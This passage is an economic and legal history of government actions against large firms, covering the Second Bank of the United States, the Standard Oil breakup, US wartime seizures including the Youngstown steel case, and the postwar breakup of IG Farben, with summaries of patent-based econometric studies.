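The federal charter expired in March 1836, but Pennsylvania had given the bank a state charter two weeks earlier, and it carried on in the same building with Biddle in charge. The federal government received $7.9 million for shares with a face value of $7 million. The private stockholders kept their shares, though Pennsylvania charged heavily for its charter. Within five years the bank had to put more than a third of its capital into the state's projects.

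Without its public duties, the bank became a speculator. It bought shares in railways, canals and more than twenty other banks, lent freely to its own officers and tried to hold up the price of cotton. For a while this seemed successful. In 1838 the Treasury was again keeping money on the bank's books, and in February 1839 Biddle was guest of honour at the White House. He retired the next month. The bank stopped paying its debts that autumn and closed for good in February 1841. It had lent so much to Southern plantation banks that, while winding up, it became one of the largest owners of plantations and enslaved people in Mississippi.

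The creditors eventually got their money back, but the stockholders got nothing. Biddle's lending policies were the main cause of their loss, although Hammond thinks Biddle would not have adopted them if Jackson had left the Bank alone.

### Did the Bank War cause the Panic of 1837?

In May 1837, two months after Jackson left office, banks across the country stopped paying out gold and silver coin. University of Texas' *The Celebrated Bank War* puts the number of people who lost their jobs in New York City alone at 50,000. For more than a century, historians mostly blamed Jackson. In their account, he removed the one institution that restrained the state banks and then gave those banks the government's money to lend. The banks lent too much, and the boom collapsed.

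Between 1832 and 1836 the stock of money rose from $150 million to $276 million, and wholesale prices rose by about half. State banks issued more money because they had more specie, although the figures seemed to fit the older account that the banks had thrown off their restraint. In *The Jacksonian Economy* (1969) the economist Peter Temin pointed out that if this account were right, the banks should have held less specie for each dollar of notes and deposits. Sylla, reviewing the book in *Jackson and Biddle Exonerated?*, reports that Temin found no change in this ratio between 1832 and 1836.

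Much of the specie was Mexican silver. American merchants had long shipped silver to China to pay for goods, but the Chinese now needed a way to pay British traders for opium. Americans could therefore buy Chinese goods with British merchants' promises to pay, which they got by selling cotton to Britain, so the silver stayed in the United States. British investors also bought large amounts of American bonds and shares, which kept the boom going. Temin blamed the crash on the Bank of England, which tightened credit in 1836 to protect its gold, and on the fall in cotton prices that followed.

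Sylla accepts Temin's explanation of the boom but is less sure about the crash. In August 1836 Jackson's administration began requiring specie for purchases of federal land. It was also moving federal deposits between regions to distribute a budget surplus to the states. Temin thought the sums were too small to matter. Sylla cites later work by Peter Rousseau showing that specie in New York City's banks fell from $5.9 million in August 1836 to $1.5 million in May 1837.

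Jackson's veto therefore probably did not create the boom, but his later policies probably made the banks more fragile. By then the country had no central bank to help them.

### An easy exit and an empty place

The Bank was unusually easy to remove because its charter had an end date. Jackson could let it expire without proving in court that the Bank had broken the law or paying its private stockholders for the lost privilege. The Dartmouth ruling protected charters as contracts, but it did not stop this one from ending on schedule. Once Jackson had vetoed the renewal bill, he needed the support of just over a third of either chamber of Congress to let the charter lapse.

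Nobody then took over the Bank's job of restraining the other banks, whose number grew from 329 in 1829 to 788 in 1837. Many of their owners had supported Jackson because they wanted to escape the Bank's demands for coin. The veto message had left open the possibility of a different national bank, and the University of Groningen's *Second Bank of the United States (1816-1836)* concludes that Jackson opposed this Bank rather than central banking in general. But no other bill to renew the charter reached him, and Hammond's evidence that Jackson wanted no currency except coin makes it doubtful he would have signed one.

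Some economists think the Bank's closure had long-run benefits. *Jackson, the Bank War, and the Legacy* (2021) accepts that the way Jackson dismantled the Bank led to a financial collapse and a recession, but finds that banking probably spread more widely afterwards and put capital to better use. However, people trusted banknotes less and held more coin, which is expensive to acquire. Sylla cites Stanley Engerman's estimate that this used up 0.1 to 0.15 percent of national output in the 1840s and 1850s. Panics also became more frequent. After a severe one in 1907, Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913, 77 years after the Bank's charter expired.

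## Standard Oil and the Sherman Act, 1870–1914

Officials who wanted to weaken the Standard Oil group had to prove in court that it had broken a law. They couldn't let its charter run out, as Jackson had done with the Second Bank, because New Jersey, which chartered the company at the head of the group, had stopped putting time limits on charters. Proving a violation took 21 years from Ohio's suit of 1890, and the owners rearranged their holdings twice during that time.

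### Refineries, railroads and pipelines

John D. Rockefeller and his partners formed the Standard Oil Company of Ohio in 1870 to refine crude oil, mainly into kerosene for lamps. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Company of New Jersey v. United States* (1911) summarises the government's charge that the company had bought all but three or four of Cleveland's 35 or 40 refineries by 1872. *Standard Oil as a Technological Innovator* (Scherer 2011) reports that it had at least 80 percent of the country's refining capacity by 1880. The company produced very little crude itself, but most drillers had to sell to it.

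Cheap transport gave Standard Oil an advantage over other refiners. A railroad that wanted a large shipper's business would publish one rate and quietly refund part of it as a rebate. A drawback was a payment to the favoured shipper out of the freight charges its rivals paid.

Suppose the published rate is $1 a barrel. The favoured refiner ships 6,000 barrels with a rebate of 40 cents on each, and its rivals ship 4,000 at the full rate. The refiner pays $3,600. If it also collects a drawback of 40 cents on each of its rivals' barrels, it gets $1,600 back, which reduces its freight cost to 33 cents a barrel. A rival has to refine oil 67 cents a barrel more cheaply to keep up. The railroad still keeps an average of 60 cents a barrel, so the rivals are paying for the refiner's advantage.

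In 1871 railroads and refiners, including Standard, planned to use both rebates and drawbacks through the South Improvement Company, but the scheme never went into effect. Rebates were common in many trades. The Cato Institute defends Standard's, arguing that railroads had high fixed costs and needed full trains, which Standard could supply, along with tank cars that it built and leased to them. This is a fair defence of a discount on Standard's own oil, but not of drawbacks, which were unrelated to the cost of carrying anyone's oil. The journalist Ida Tarbell later described a drawback that was actually paid in 1885, when a small Ohio railroad charged the refiner George Rice 35 cents a barrel and passed 25 cents of it to Standard, which paid 10 cents on its own shipments.

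Standard also bought pipelines. The government alleged that by 1882 the company controlled the lines from the oil fields to the main refining cities, and 90 percent of the whole business. An independent refiner might then depend on its largest competitor for crude.

### From trust to holding company

Most states did not let one corporation own shares in another, which made a group of this size awkward to run. Standard's lawyer, Samuel Dodd, used the law of trusts to get round this. In January 1882 the owners of some forty companies handed their shares to nine trustees, including Rockefeller, and received certificates for a portion of the combined profits. According to the law professor Christina Sautter, the trustees held all the stock of 14 companies and controlling stakes in 26 more. Each company still existed in law, but the nine trustees voted the shares.

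The agreement was secret until a New York senate committee obtained it in 1888. Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, read it and concluded that Standard Oil of Ohio had exceeded its charter by taking part (Lamoreaux 2023, *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations in the Gilded Age and Progressive Era*). He brought a *quo warranto* suit, and in March 1892 the Ohio Supreme Court declared the agreement void.

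The trustees announced that they were dissolving the trust. According to the federal government, they only moved their shares in 64 of its 84 companies into some of the other 20, which they still controlled. Ohio began contempt proceedings in 1897.

New Jersey began to let corporations hold shares in other corporations in 1888, and by 1896 it had removed nearly all its limits on what a company could do. In 1899 Standard's owners raised the capital of their New Jersey company from $10 million to $110 million and exchanged its shares for shares in the group's other companies. The New Jersey company thus became a holding company, one whose main business is owning controlling shares in others. New Jersey earned so much from such companies that it had paid off its debt by 1902.

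Lamoreaux thinks other historians have greatly exaggerated the race among states to weaken their company laws, and counts only six states besides New Jersey that let corporations own shares in other corporations in 1903. But Standard needed only one such state, though New Jersey could not protect it elsewhere, because every state could set conditions for outside companies or shut them out.

### The Sherman Act and the sugar case

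Congress passed the Sherman Act on 2 July 1890. Section 1 made illegal "every contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrained trade between states or with foreign countries. Section 2 made it a crime to monopolize, or try to monopolize, any part of that trade. Offenders faced up to a $5,000 fine and a year in prison, and the government could also ask a court to stop the offence. Congress did not define restraint of trade or monopolizing.

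In 1895 the Supreme Court made the Act almost useless against companies like Standard. The American Sugar Refining Company had bought its main rivals and controlled nearly all the country's sugar refining. In *United States v. E. C. Knight Co.* the Court ruled that refining was manufacturing, which only the states could regulate. Two years later, the Court held that the Act applied to railroads that agreed on freight rates, and that it banned even reasonable restraints of trade.

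Bittlingmayer (1996) points out that federal law treated cartels more harshly than merged firms, especially until 1904. Rivals that could not lawfully agree on a price could still merge and set one. By Sautter's count, more than 1,800 manufacturing firms disappeared in mergers between 1895 and 1904, though the Sherman Act was only one of the reasons.

The Supreme Court changed direction in 1904. The Northern Securities Company was a New Jersey holding company that owned two competing railroads, the Northern Pacific and the Great Northern. President Theodore Roosevelt's administration sued, and the Court ruled five to four that the company must give up control of the railroads. Standard Oil was also a New Jersey holding company, but its lawyers argued that its case was different because the railroads had been competitors, while the same group of men had always owned the Standard companies.

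### The coalition against Standard

Tarbell's history of Standard Oil ran in *McClure's* magazine from 1902 and came out as a book in 1904. The Cato Institute stresses that she blamed Rockefeller for ruining her father, who made wooden oil barrels, and that her brother William, who vetted her articles, was treasurer of Pure Oil, a rival. These are good reasons to check her claims, but they do not show that the claims were false. The courts later took their own evidence.

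The price of crude fell sharply in Kansas, and drillers blamed Standard, their main buyer. The state began a campaign against the company in 1904. Standard worsened its position by threatening to boycott Kansas oil. The Illinois House of Representatives resolved to lend Kansas $100,000 for a state-owned refinery, and Missouri, Ohio and Texas joined Kansas in suing Standard. In the summer of 1906, prosecutors from these states met in St. Louis to plan their cases together.

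The penalties varied widely. Kansas collected $500 in each of fifty counties. The $25,000 total was trivial to Standard but about as much as the attorney general's office spent in a year. Texas fined Waters-Pierce, a Standard subsidiary, more than $1.6 million and cancelled its permit to do business in the state.

Drillers also struck oil in Texas in 1901, at the huge Spindletop field, and local producers were determined to keep Standard out. Lamoreaux argues that the state's decades of lawsuits may have done more to shape the refining industry than the Supreme Court did. This weakens the argument that the market was already curbing Standard on its own. Some of the rivals that had cut Standard's share of refining to under 70 percent by 1911, such as Texaco and Gulf, had grown in a state whose government was fighting Standard.

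State prosecutors were most active in the West, where farmers had political influence, and least active in the Northeast, where most of the trusts had their headquarters. New York's attorneys general left Standard alone. In other states, independent refiners and drillers supplied money and witnesses. Shippers had a separate complaint against railroads that gave secret discounts to favoured customers.

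Roosevelt acted against trusts selectively because he distinguished good ones from bad. Robert Davidson, the Texas attorney general, rejected that distinction, saying that white and black horses were the same because "they both kick." In 1903, at Roosevelt's urging, Congress created the Bureau of Corporations to investigate large companies. The Bureau reported in 1906 that Standard was still getting secret freight rates. Lamoreaux thinks Standard's bullying in Kansas helped prompt both this investigation and the federal suit.

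### The judgment of 1911

The Justice Department sued Standard Oil in St. Louis on 15 November 1906. The defendants included 71 companies and partnerships, along with Rockefeller and six associates. The evidence took nearly two years to collect and filled 23 volumes. Four federal judges found for the government in 1909, and the Supreme Court ruled on 15 May 1911.

Chief Justice Edward White used the case to reinterpret the Sherman Act. He wrote that a literal ban on every restraint of trade would destroy the right to make contracts. Because Congress had not defined the term, he reasoned, it must have meant judges to apply the common-law standard. Under this "rule of reason", the Act prohibits only restraints that are unreasonable, or "undue". Courts must consider how an agreement or combination affects competition and what the people behind it intended.

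White then applied the rule to Standard. He held that putting so many companies under one holding company created a presumption that the owners meant to dominate the industry by means other than normal growth, and that their conduct made the presumption conclusive. They had driven out competitors, taken control of the means of transport and divided the country into sales districts, assigning one subsidiary to each and keeping the others out.

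Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed that Standard had broken the law but accused his colleagues of rewriting it by reading in the word "unreasonable." The Court had refused to do this in 1897, saying that only Congress could amend the Act. Standard would have lost under either reading, so the change mattered mainly to later defendants.

### Predatory or efficient?

Standard's lawyers argued that the company had grown through lawful competition and brilliant management, and had made oil products cheaper. The U.S. Supreme Court called the evidence on this "a jungle of conflicting testimony" and did not try to settle the question.

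According to Scherer, the Bureau of Corporations found in 1907 that the gap between crude and refined oil prices had narrowed most between 1866 and 1872, before Standard had much influence. It also found that in the early twentieth century Standard's refineries had much the same unit costs as those of the larger of its rivals. The Bureau granted that Standard had achieved some economies of scale, but thought costs would have fallen without the company.

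The best-known charge against Standard is that it sold below cost to bankrupt its rivals and then raised prices. McGee (1958) challenged this, and many economists have agreed with him. A company with three-quarters of a town's sales loses about three dollars in a price war for every dollar its rivals lose. It recovers this loss only if no new competitor appears when prices go up again, so buying the rival is often cheaper. The government had answered part of this objection at the trial, when it argued that Standard cut prices only where it had competition and made up the loss elsewhere.

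McGee is probably right that price wars were not Standard Oil's main method, but White's judgment did not depend on them. The Bureau's cost figures make it hard to believe that efficiency alone gave the company up to 90 percent of the industry. Its purchases of competitors and control of transport explain more of its share.

### The same owners, in 34 companies

The Court ordered the New Jersey company to distribute its shares in the subsidiaries to its own stockholders in proportion to their holdings. Someone with 1 percent of the parent received about 1 percent of the Buckeye Pipe Line Company, which the parent owned practically outright, and just over half a percent of Chesebrough, the maker of Vaseline, of which the parent owned 56 percent. Rockefeller had about a quarter of the parent, so he received about a quarter of most of the pieces. There were now 34 separate companies, and at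 first the same people owned all of them.

The lower court had also forbidden the companies to trade across state lines until the breakup was complete. The justices lifted this ban because they feared a sudden stop in oil supplies would hurt the public. They also extended the deadline from thirty days to at least six months and let the new companies make ordinary contracts with one another, for example to share tank cars or connect pipelines. Harlan feared this would invite them to cooperate too much.

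Standard Oil's investors did very well after the breakup. In *'Trustbusting' Helps Consumers*, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader says that their holdings rose 47 percent in the following year, while the Dow Jones average rose 7.6 percent. Roosevelt joked that Wall Street was praying, "give us another dissolution." Rockefeller's fortune grew from about $300 million in May 1911 to more than $900 million by the end of 1913.

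Economists have used share prices to infer what investors expected from such breakups. *The Competitive Effects of Trust-Busting* (Burns, 1977) did so with portfolios of shares. An event study compares a share's return around a piece of news with the return predicted from the wider market, and the difference is called the abnormal return. *Titan Agonistes* (Reksulak and colleagues, 2004) found no statistically significant abnormal return around the major events in the Standard case. If investors had expected the Court to end the company's monopoly profits, the shares should have fallen. But Standard was not listed on the New York Stock Exchange and published no annual reports, so its share price was an imperfect guide.

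The later rise is harder to explain. *Titan Agonistes* found no support for any of the explanations it tested. These included rising demand for gasoline, which had overtaken kerosene in sales by 1910, and the new information that came out once the successors' shares traded publicly.

Motorists did not benefit quickly from the breakup. Gasoline rose from 9.5 cents a gallon in October 1911 to 17 cents in January 1913, but new cars were adding to demand, so the rise cannot be blamed on the breakup. Competition increased over time. Taylor reports in *Do court-ordered breakups spur innovation?* that Standard had refined about three-quarters of American crude, while its successors together refined 44 percent in 1919. Some of this decline would have happened anyway, since Standard had been losing market share for years.

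The evidence on innovation is more favourable to the breakup, though it depends heavily on one invention. William Burton, a chemist at Standard Oil of Indiana, was working on thermal cracking, which uses heat and pressure to break heavy oil into lighter products. It more than doubled the gasoline a refiner could get from a barrel. Standard Oil's headquarters thought building it at full scale was foolhardy, and Burton got permission only when the Indiana company became independent.

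Scherer finds that the number of refining patents did not grow while Standard Oil was dominant and rose substantially after the breakup. Taylor tested whether the breakup explains this increase, using data from 1876 to 1922 and controlling for the price and output of crude oil. The breakup made no clear difference in those years, and growing demand for oil explained much more. Taylor sees signs that the breakup had a benefit over several decades but cannot separate it from the general trend.

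### The laws of 1914

New Jersey turned against holding companies in 1913, when Woodrow Wilson, its governor and the president-elect, pushed through seven antitrust laws. Companies moved to Delaware, which had copied New Jersey's old rules, and New Jersey soon retreated.

Many in Congress thought the rule of reason gave judges too much discretion, and many businessmen wanted to know in advance what was illegal. The Clayton Act, which President Wilson signed in 1914, therefore named particular practices. It restricted price discrimination, exclusive deals and the purchase of shares in another company, where the effect might be "substantially to lessen competition", so the government no longer had to wait for a monopoly to form before acting.

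The Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914 replaced the Bureau of Corporations with a permanent commission, which could order companies to stop "unfair methods of competition". But the merger rule in the Clayton Act, passed the same year, covered only purchases of shares. A company could still buy a rival's factories until Congress extended the rule to purchases of assets in 1950.

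## Wartime seizures, 1917–1952

In December 1917, with the United States at war with Germany, President Wilson put nearly all the country's railroads under one federal manager. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take private property for public use without "just compensation", and in peacetime an agency that wants a factory usually has to go to court for it. In wartime, Congress has let presidents take property first and settle the price later. It has also let them take enemy property without paying.

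Between 1916 and 1952, Congress passed at least 16 laws that let the executive seize factories, transport or communications. Justice Felix Frankfurter listed them in the U.S. Supreme Court's 1952 steel mills case. Each had limits, such as an end date or a defined emergency. Presidents also seized companies without citing any of these laws. The ABA Journal article *April 8, 1952* says Americans broadly tolerated this, though the legal authority was vague.

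### The railroads

The railroads could not cope with wartime traffic, and according to *Railroad Control Act 40 Stat. 451 (1918)*, service virtually stopped during the severe winter of 1917–18. Railroad executives had already formed a committee to coordinate the lines. But Wilson (1917) explained in *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems* that sending freight by the best route took earnings away from some companies, and the committee had no power to make up their losses. Antitrust law was another obstacle. Financial History (2024) describes the choice as either suspending most of that law so the railroads could operate as one company, or taking them over.

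Wilson took possession of the railroads at noon on 28 December, using a clause in a 1916 army spending act. He put William McAdoo, the secretary of the Treasury, in charge. The companies' boards, officers and employees were to go on running the lines in the companies' names unless McAdoo ordered otherwise, and the companies could keep paying their regular dividends.

In March 1918 the U.S. Congress (1918) set the payment for each railroad at up to its average yearly operating income for the three years ending in June 1917. A railroad that had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in those years could get $10 million a year. The government would cover the shortfall if the railroad earned only $7 million under federal control, and keep the extra $3 million if it earned $13 million. The government also promised to return the property in substantially as good repair as it had found it.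 A company that disputed the amount could go to a board of referees and then to the Court of Claims.

The railroad owners gave up control of rates, routes and wages for about two years in return for a safe income. McAdoo's administration raised wages and recognised the eight-hour day for two million workers. The government spent about $1.12 billion more than the lines earned, mostly on improvements and equipment.

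Congress had called the 1918 Act emergency legislation and left open who should own the railroads in future. McAdoo later asked to keep control for five years, and the railroad unions wanted the government to buy the lines. Congress refused both. Owners wanted their property back, and many shippers resented the higher freight rates. The Act allowed federal control for up to 21 months after the ratification of peace. That period had not begun when the companies got their lines back on 1 March 1920, because the Senate had not approved the peace treaty. According to *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*, the government guaranteed their profits for another six months and agreed to provide more than $530 million. The government had already returned the telephone and telegraph lines, which it had run for a year from 1918.

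### German patents

The United States treated German companies much more harshly. Before the war, they dominated the American market for synthetic chemicals. The Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917 let American firms use enemy-owned patents if this helped the war effort. In March 1918 Congress gave an official called the Alien Property Custodian the power to sell enemy property. One week before the armistice, Congress confiscated all enemy-owned patents.

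In 1919 the Custodian's office sold the chemical patents for about $250,000 to the Chemical Foundation, a private company set up to license them to American manufacturers. Its president, Francis Garvan, was also the Custodian. The government later sued to undo the sale, arguing that the price was far too low, but the Supreme Court upheld the sale in 1926. The Foundation licensed 727 chemical patents to 326 American firms, on terms that let several firms use the same patent.

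In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) tested whether licensing confiscated German patents to American firms helped or discouraged American inventors. Cheap access to German inventions might have made it less worthwhile for Americans to develop their own, but it could also have taught them how to. The study covers 128,953 US patents granted between 1875 and 1939 in 7,248 narrow fields of chemistry. In 336 of these fields, at least one American firm had licensed a confiscated patent.

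The method is called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in American patenting in the licensed fields with the change in the others. In simplified form, the equation is:

US patents in a field and year = β × (licensed field) × (after 1918) + γ × (foreign patents) + field effect + year effect + error

The field effect removes lasting differences between, say, dyes and solvents. The year effect removes anything that affected all fields equally, such as a general improvement in scientific training. The coefficient β is therefore the number of extra American patents per year in a licensed field.

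Moser and Voena estimated that licensing added an average of 0.151 American patents a year in each affected field, or 0.255 without the adjustment for foreign patents. The average field produced 0.619 American patents a year after the war, so licensing raised invention by roughly 24 to 40 percent. The increase became statistically significant in 1927 and reached its full size only after 1931, when most of the licences were about ten years old.

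This was partly because the patents left out some of what a manufacturer needed to know. BASF had patented its ammonia process without giving details of the catalysts. Du Pont's first batches of indigo dye came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired both the patents and the machinery of Bayer, a German firm that later became part of IG Farben, the combine the Allies broke up after 1945. Winthrop still could not make Bayer's 63 drugs, because the authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors and nobody else knew how to run the machines.

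American firms chose which patents to license, so they might have picked fields that were going to grow anyway. To check this, Moser and Voena used the number of enemy patents available in each field, rather than the number licensed, and still found an effect. They also found no increase in patenting in the licensed fields by French inventors, who could not get the licences. Germans received 259 US patents in these classes in 1911, 32 in 1919 and 353 in 1930, so the confiscation did not drive them away for long. The results are good evidence that the seizure helped American inventors, though patent counts do not measure how much each invention was worth.

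### Montgomery Ward and the seizures of the Second World War

Frankfurter's tables list about fifty seizures in labour disputes between June 1941 and Japan's surrender in 1945, and eight for other reasons. Many more companies were seized than these figures suggest, since a single order could cover all the railroads or hundreds of coal mines. In June 1943 Congress passed the Smith–Connally Act, which let the president seize plants useful to the war effort. Congress was responding to more than a thousand strikes, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*.

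Resistance from either employers or workers could lead to a seizure. The government seized Hughes Tool and a Humble Oil refinery, where nobody was on strike, because the employers resisted terms the National War Labor Board had recommended that protected union membership. In August 1944 the army took over Philadelphia's transit system because employees had struck against a Board ruling on racial segregation. The eight other seizures were mostly of badly run suppliers. The navy seized one company because it refused the navy's prices, and another seizure followed $1.4 million of apparent bribes to procurement officers.

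The most controversial seizure was of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department-store company with 78,000 employees and 30 million customers. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, hated unions and President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. In 1943 he refused to renew a union contract at the company's Chicago warehouse or obey the Board, and in April 1944 the workers struck. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) describes what followed.

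Avery's lawyers argued that selling goods by mail had little to do with the war. Francis Biddle, the attorney general, replied that farmers depended on the company, and that it had called itself essential when it wanted priority access to scarce materials. He added that the president had the power to prevent serious labour disturbances in wartime even without a statute. Roosevelt ordered the seizure on 25 April. Two days later Avery refused to leave his office, and Biddle told soldiers to remove him. He shouted "You New Dealer!" at Biddle, and two soldiers carried him out. Newspapers across the country put a photograph of the removal on their front pages.

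About 60 percent of Americans told Gallup the seizure was a mistake. Avery went on managing most of the business by telephone, and the government gave the company back in less than two weeks. In December, after another strike, the government seized Montgomery Ward's operations in nine cities and kept them until October 1945. A district court ruled the seizure illegal, but an appeals court held that "production" in the Smith–Connally Act included handling and transporting goods. The war ended before the Supreme Court could decide.

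### Why the government gave the companies back

In most of these cases the government wanted work to continue and had no wish to own the business, so it had little reason to stay once the two sides had settled. It held Cleveland's electric company for only two days in January 1945. Longer seizures also cost more, since the government owed the owners for the use of their property. The lasting gains went mainly to workers, because employers generally kept the wages and conditions that officials had introduced.

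Officials could seize so many companies because they seldom had to run them. They usually kept the existing managers or brought in another company. In 1918 the army put the American Can Company in charge of a failing gun maker, and in 1943 the navy had the Todd shipyard company run a Los Angeles shipbuilder. The government most needed inspectors, accountants and lawyers, and enough cooperation from workers. Workers did not always cooperate. Officials took over the coal mines in May 1943, but the miners stopped work twice more in June.

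### Hugo Junkers

The German government permanently took over a company in peacetime by threatening its owner. Hugo Junkers, a pioneer of all-metal aircraft, owned one of Germany's largest aircraft makers, in Dessau. After Hitler came to power in January 1933, Hermann Göring's aviation ministry wanted the company for secret rearmament and did not trust Junkers to run it. The authorities threatened to prosecute him for treason, and he signed over his patents in June 1933 and 51 percent of his companies' shares in October. The authorities also banned him from Dessau and confined him to his home in Bavaria, where he died in February 1935. His widow sold the remaining shares to the state that year.

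Avery insulted the attorney general and was still free to go home and fight the seizure in court. Junkers had no such protection, because a decree of February 1933 had suspended the constitution's guarantees of personal liberty and property. Justice Robert Jackson noted in the U.S. Supreme Court's steel case that German governments had used the emergency power behind that decree more than 250 times in 13 years. Like the Americans, the ministry needed managers, so it put a steel executive, Heinrich Koppenberg, in charge. It kept the engineers and workers, and the company became one of the air force's main suppliers.

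### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began. The act originally had seven titles (Levin 2025), four of which Congress let lapse in 1953.

| Title | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| I | Priority for government orders; allocation of materials | In the current Act |
| II | Requisition of property | Lapsed 30 June 1953 |
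| III | Expansion of productive capacity and supply | In the current Act |
| IV | Wage and price controls | Lapsed 30 April 1953 |
| V | Settlement of labour disputes | Lapsed 30 April 1953 |
| VI | Control of consumer and property credit | Lapsed 30 June 1953 |
| VII | General provisions | In the current Act |

Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the president can make a company accept a government order and fill it before its other orders. A company that wilfully refuses commits a crime. Title III lets the government lend money or promise purchases so that companies will build more capacity. Presidents have used the Act for products as different as missiles and baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2026, the US government threatened to use it against an AI company.

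The Act no longer lets a president requisition property, and it does not authorise him to take over a company or replace its managers. The regulations under Title I also let a company reject an order for something it does not supply. The Selective Service Act of 1948, however, lets the president seize a plant that refuses a compulsory government order.

Even in 1952, when Title II was still in force, requisition was slow. The president had to find that the need was immediate, that no other source would do and that he had tried other reasonable ways of getting the property. An owner who rejected the government's price received 75 percent of it promptly and could sue for the rest.

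### The steel mills

In late 1951 steelworkers and their employers failed to agree on a new contract. The union called a national strike for 9 April 1952. A few hours before it was due to begin, President Harry Truman ordered his secretary of commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills, arguing that a stoppage would endanger troops in Korea. The companies' presidents were to run the mills for the government. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again 12 days later, but Congress took no action.

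Truman had no statute to rely on. The Smith–Connally powers had expired, and in 1947 the House had voted down a proposal for new seizure powers by more than three to one. The government admitted that it had not met the conditions for requisition under the Defense Production Act, and called that procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". It argued instead that the Constitution gave the president the power to seize the mills. According to Waxman and Weitzman, its lawyers copied much of this argument almost word for word from the Montgomery Ward briefs.

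On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the seizure order amounted to making law, which only Congress may do. Justice William Douglas added that a seizure obliges the government to pay the owners, and that only Congress can raise the funds.

Later courts have relied most on Jackson's separate opinion, which makes a president's power depend on what Congress has done. When Congress has authorised an action, the president has his own power plus all that Congress can delegate. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory. When he acts against the will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb", and courts can uphold his action only if the Constitution puts the matter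 beyond Congress's control. Jackson placed the steel seizure in the last group, because Congress had laid down other procedures and Truman had ignored them.

The judgment limited the president much more than the state. Congress could have authorised the seizure in advance or approved it afterwards, and Jackson thought Congress could grant emergency powers quickly enough that the president would not need unwritten ones. He also warned that no court could preserve Congress's power if Congress failed to use it.

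Truman returned the mills at once, and the steelworkers walked out. He asked Congress for authority to seize them again, but it refused. The strike lasted 53 days and ended with higher wages and higher steel prices.

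## The breakup of IG Farben and the Japanese zaibatsu, 1945–1960

The Supreme Court forced Truman to give back the steel mills, but no local court or parliament could overrule the generals who governed Germany and Japan after 1945. They broke up the business groups that had supplied the two countries' war efforts, a policy called deconcentration. The biggest targets were IG Farben, a German chemical company, and the zaibatsu, family-controlled groups that dominated Japanese banking, trade and heavy industry.

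### IG Farben

Germany's main chemical makers had worked together in cartels since 1904. German law let any member leave a cartel at will, so no firm dared give up its own name or sales force. In 1925 the companies solved this by merging into IG Farben, which became the largest chemical company in the world. *Competition and Innovation* (Poege, 2022) reports that it produced 5.8 percent of all patents by German inventors and up to 16.5 percent of those in chemistry.

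Hitler's government wanted to be able to fight without imports, and IG Farben made much of the synthetic fuel and rubber this required. The company also acquired chemical plants in occupied countries and used slave labour from concentration camps. It began building one of its most advanced factories at Auschwitz but never finished it. One of its subsidiaries supplied Zyklon B, the pesticide that the SS used to murder more than a million people at Auschwitz and other camps.

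On 30 November 1945 the commanders of the four occupying powers signed the Control Council's *Law No. 9*, which gave them legal title to everything IG Farben owned in Germany. Their stated reason was that the company had "knowingly and prominently" built up Germany's war potential. The Ashburton Guardian's *Two New Laws* (1945) put the number of seized plants at 300. The commanders planned to hand over some plants as reparations, destroy those built for war and spread the ownership of the rest. In early 1947 the American and British authorities issued general decartelization laws that banned cartels in their zones and let officials break up companies they considered too powerful.

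American prosecutors indicted 24 of the company's executives, and 23 stood trial at Nuremberg from August 1947. In July 1948 the judges acquitted all of them of planning or waging aggressive war, but convicted 13 of plundering occupied countries, using slave labour, or both. TU Freiberg's *The Corporation on Trial* says the court found no complicity in the mass murder or in the supply of the gas. The sentences ran from 18 months to eight years, and the men most directly involved in building the Auschwitz factory received the longest.

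Most of the convicted IG Farben executives continued their careers. The court sentenced Max Ilgner to three years for plunder, but he went free almost at once and later chaired a Swiss chemical company. Fritz ter Meer, who got seven years, became chairman of Bayer's supervisory board in 1956.

### Three zones, three companies

The Allies had seized IG Farben together, but each ran the plants in its own zone. The Soviets dismantled much of what they held and put the rest under state ownership. In the west, the plants around Ludwigshafen (later BASF) were in the French zone, those around Leverkusen (Bayer) in the British zone and those around Frankfurt (Hoechst) in the American zone.

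American officials at first wanted to split IG Farben into much smaller companies and began doing so in their zone, but by 1952 Hoechst had largely reassembled itself. The Allies dropped a plan to put the synthetic-fibre plants into a separate company, mainly because the British backed Bayer, which stood to lose a plant. By then each western occupier was protecting the part of IG Farben it controlled.

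The three large successors became legal companies between December 1951 and January 1952, alongside about a dozen smaller ones. As in the Standard Oil breakup, the stockholders received shares in each of the new companies. The successors divided the patents mostly according to where the inventors had worked, and each got free licences to use the others'. Dividing the patents was fairly simple because IG Farben had left research to its regional works and had at least 25 laboratories. BASF received more than 2,200 patents from its own units and only 26 from the others.

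### Did the breakup increase innovation?

Poege used this geography to study whether competition encourages invention. The study measures how concentrated patenting was in 135 fields of chemistry with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each firm's percentage share of patents. A field where one firm holds all the patents scores 10,000. If a firm with 60 percent of the patents splits into three equal parts, the parts together add 1,200 to the index, down from 3,600 before the split.

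Before the war, IG Farben held almost all of the group's patents in its own name. Poege used the inventors' locations and careers to link as many as 90 percent of these patents to the successor companies, and then calculated how far the index would have fallen if the breakup had happened before the war.

| Field | IG Farben's share of patents, 1925–39 | Index with IG Farben whole | Index with IG Farben split |
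|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo-based dyes | 76% | 5,910 | 1,582 |
| Synthetic plastics | 51% | 2,647 | 869 |
| Pesticides | 31% | 1,078 | 380 |
| Drug development | 15% | 253 | 107 |

The study then asks whether patenting grew more after 1952 in the fields where the index fell furthest. This is the difference-in-differences method that Moser and Voena used on the German patents confiscated in the First World War. In simplified form:

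log(patents in a field and year) = β × log(fall in the index) × (after the breakup) + field effect + year effect + error

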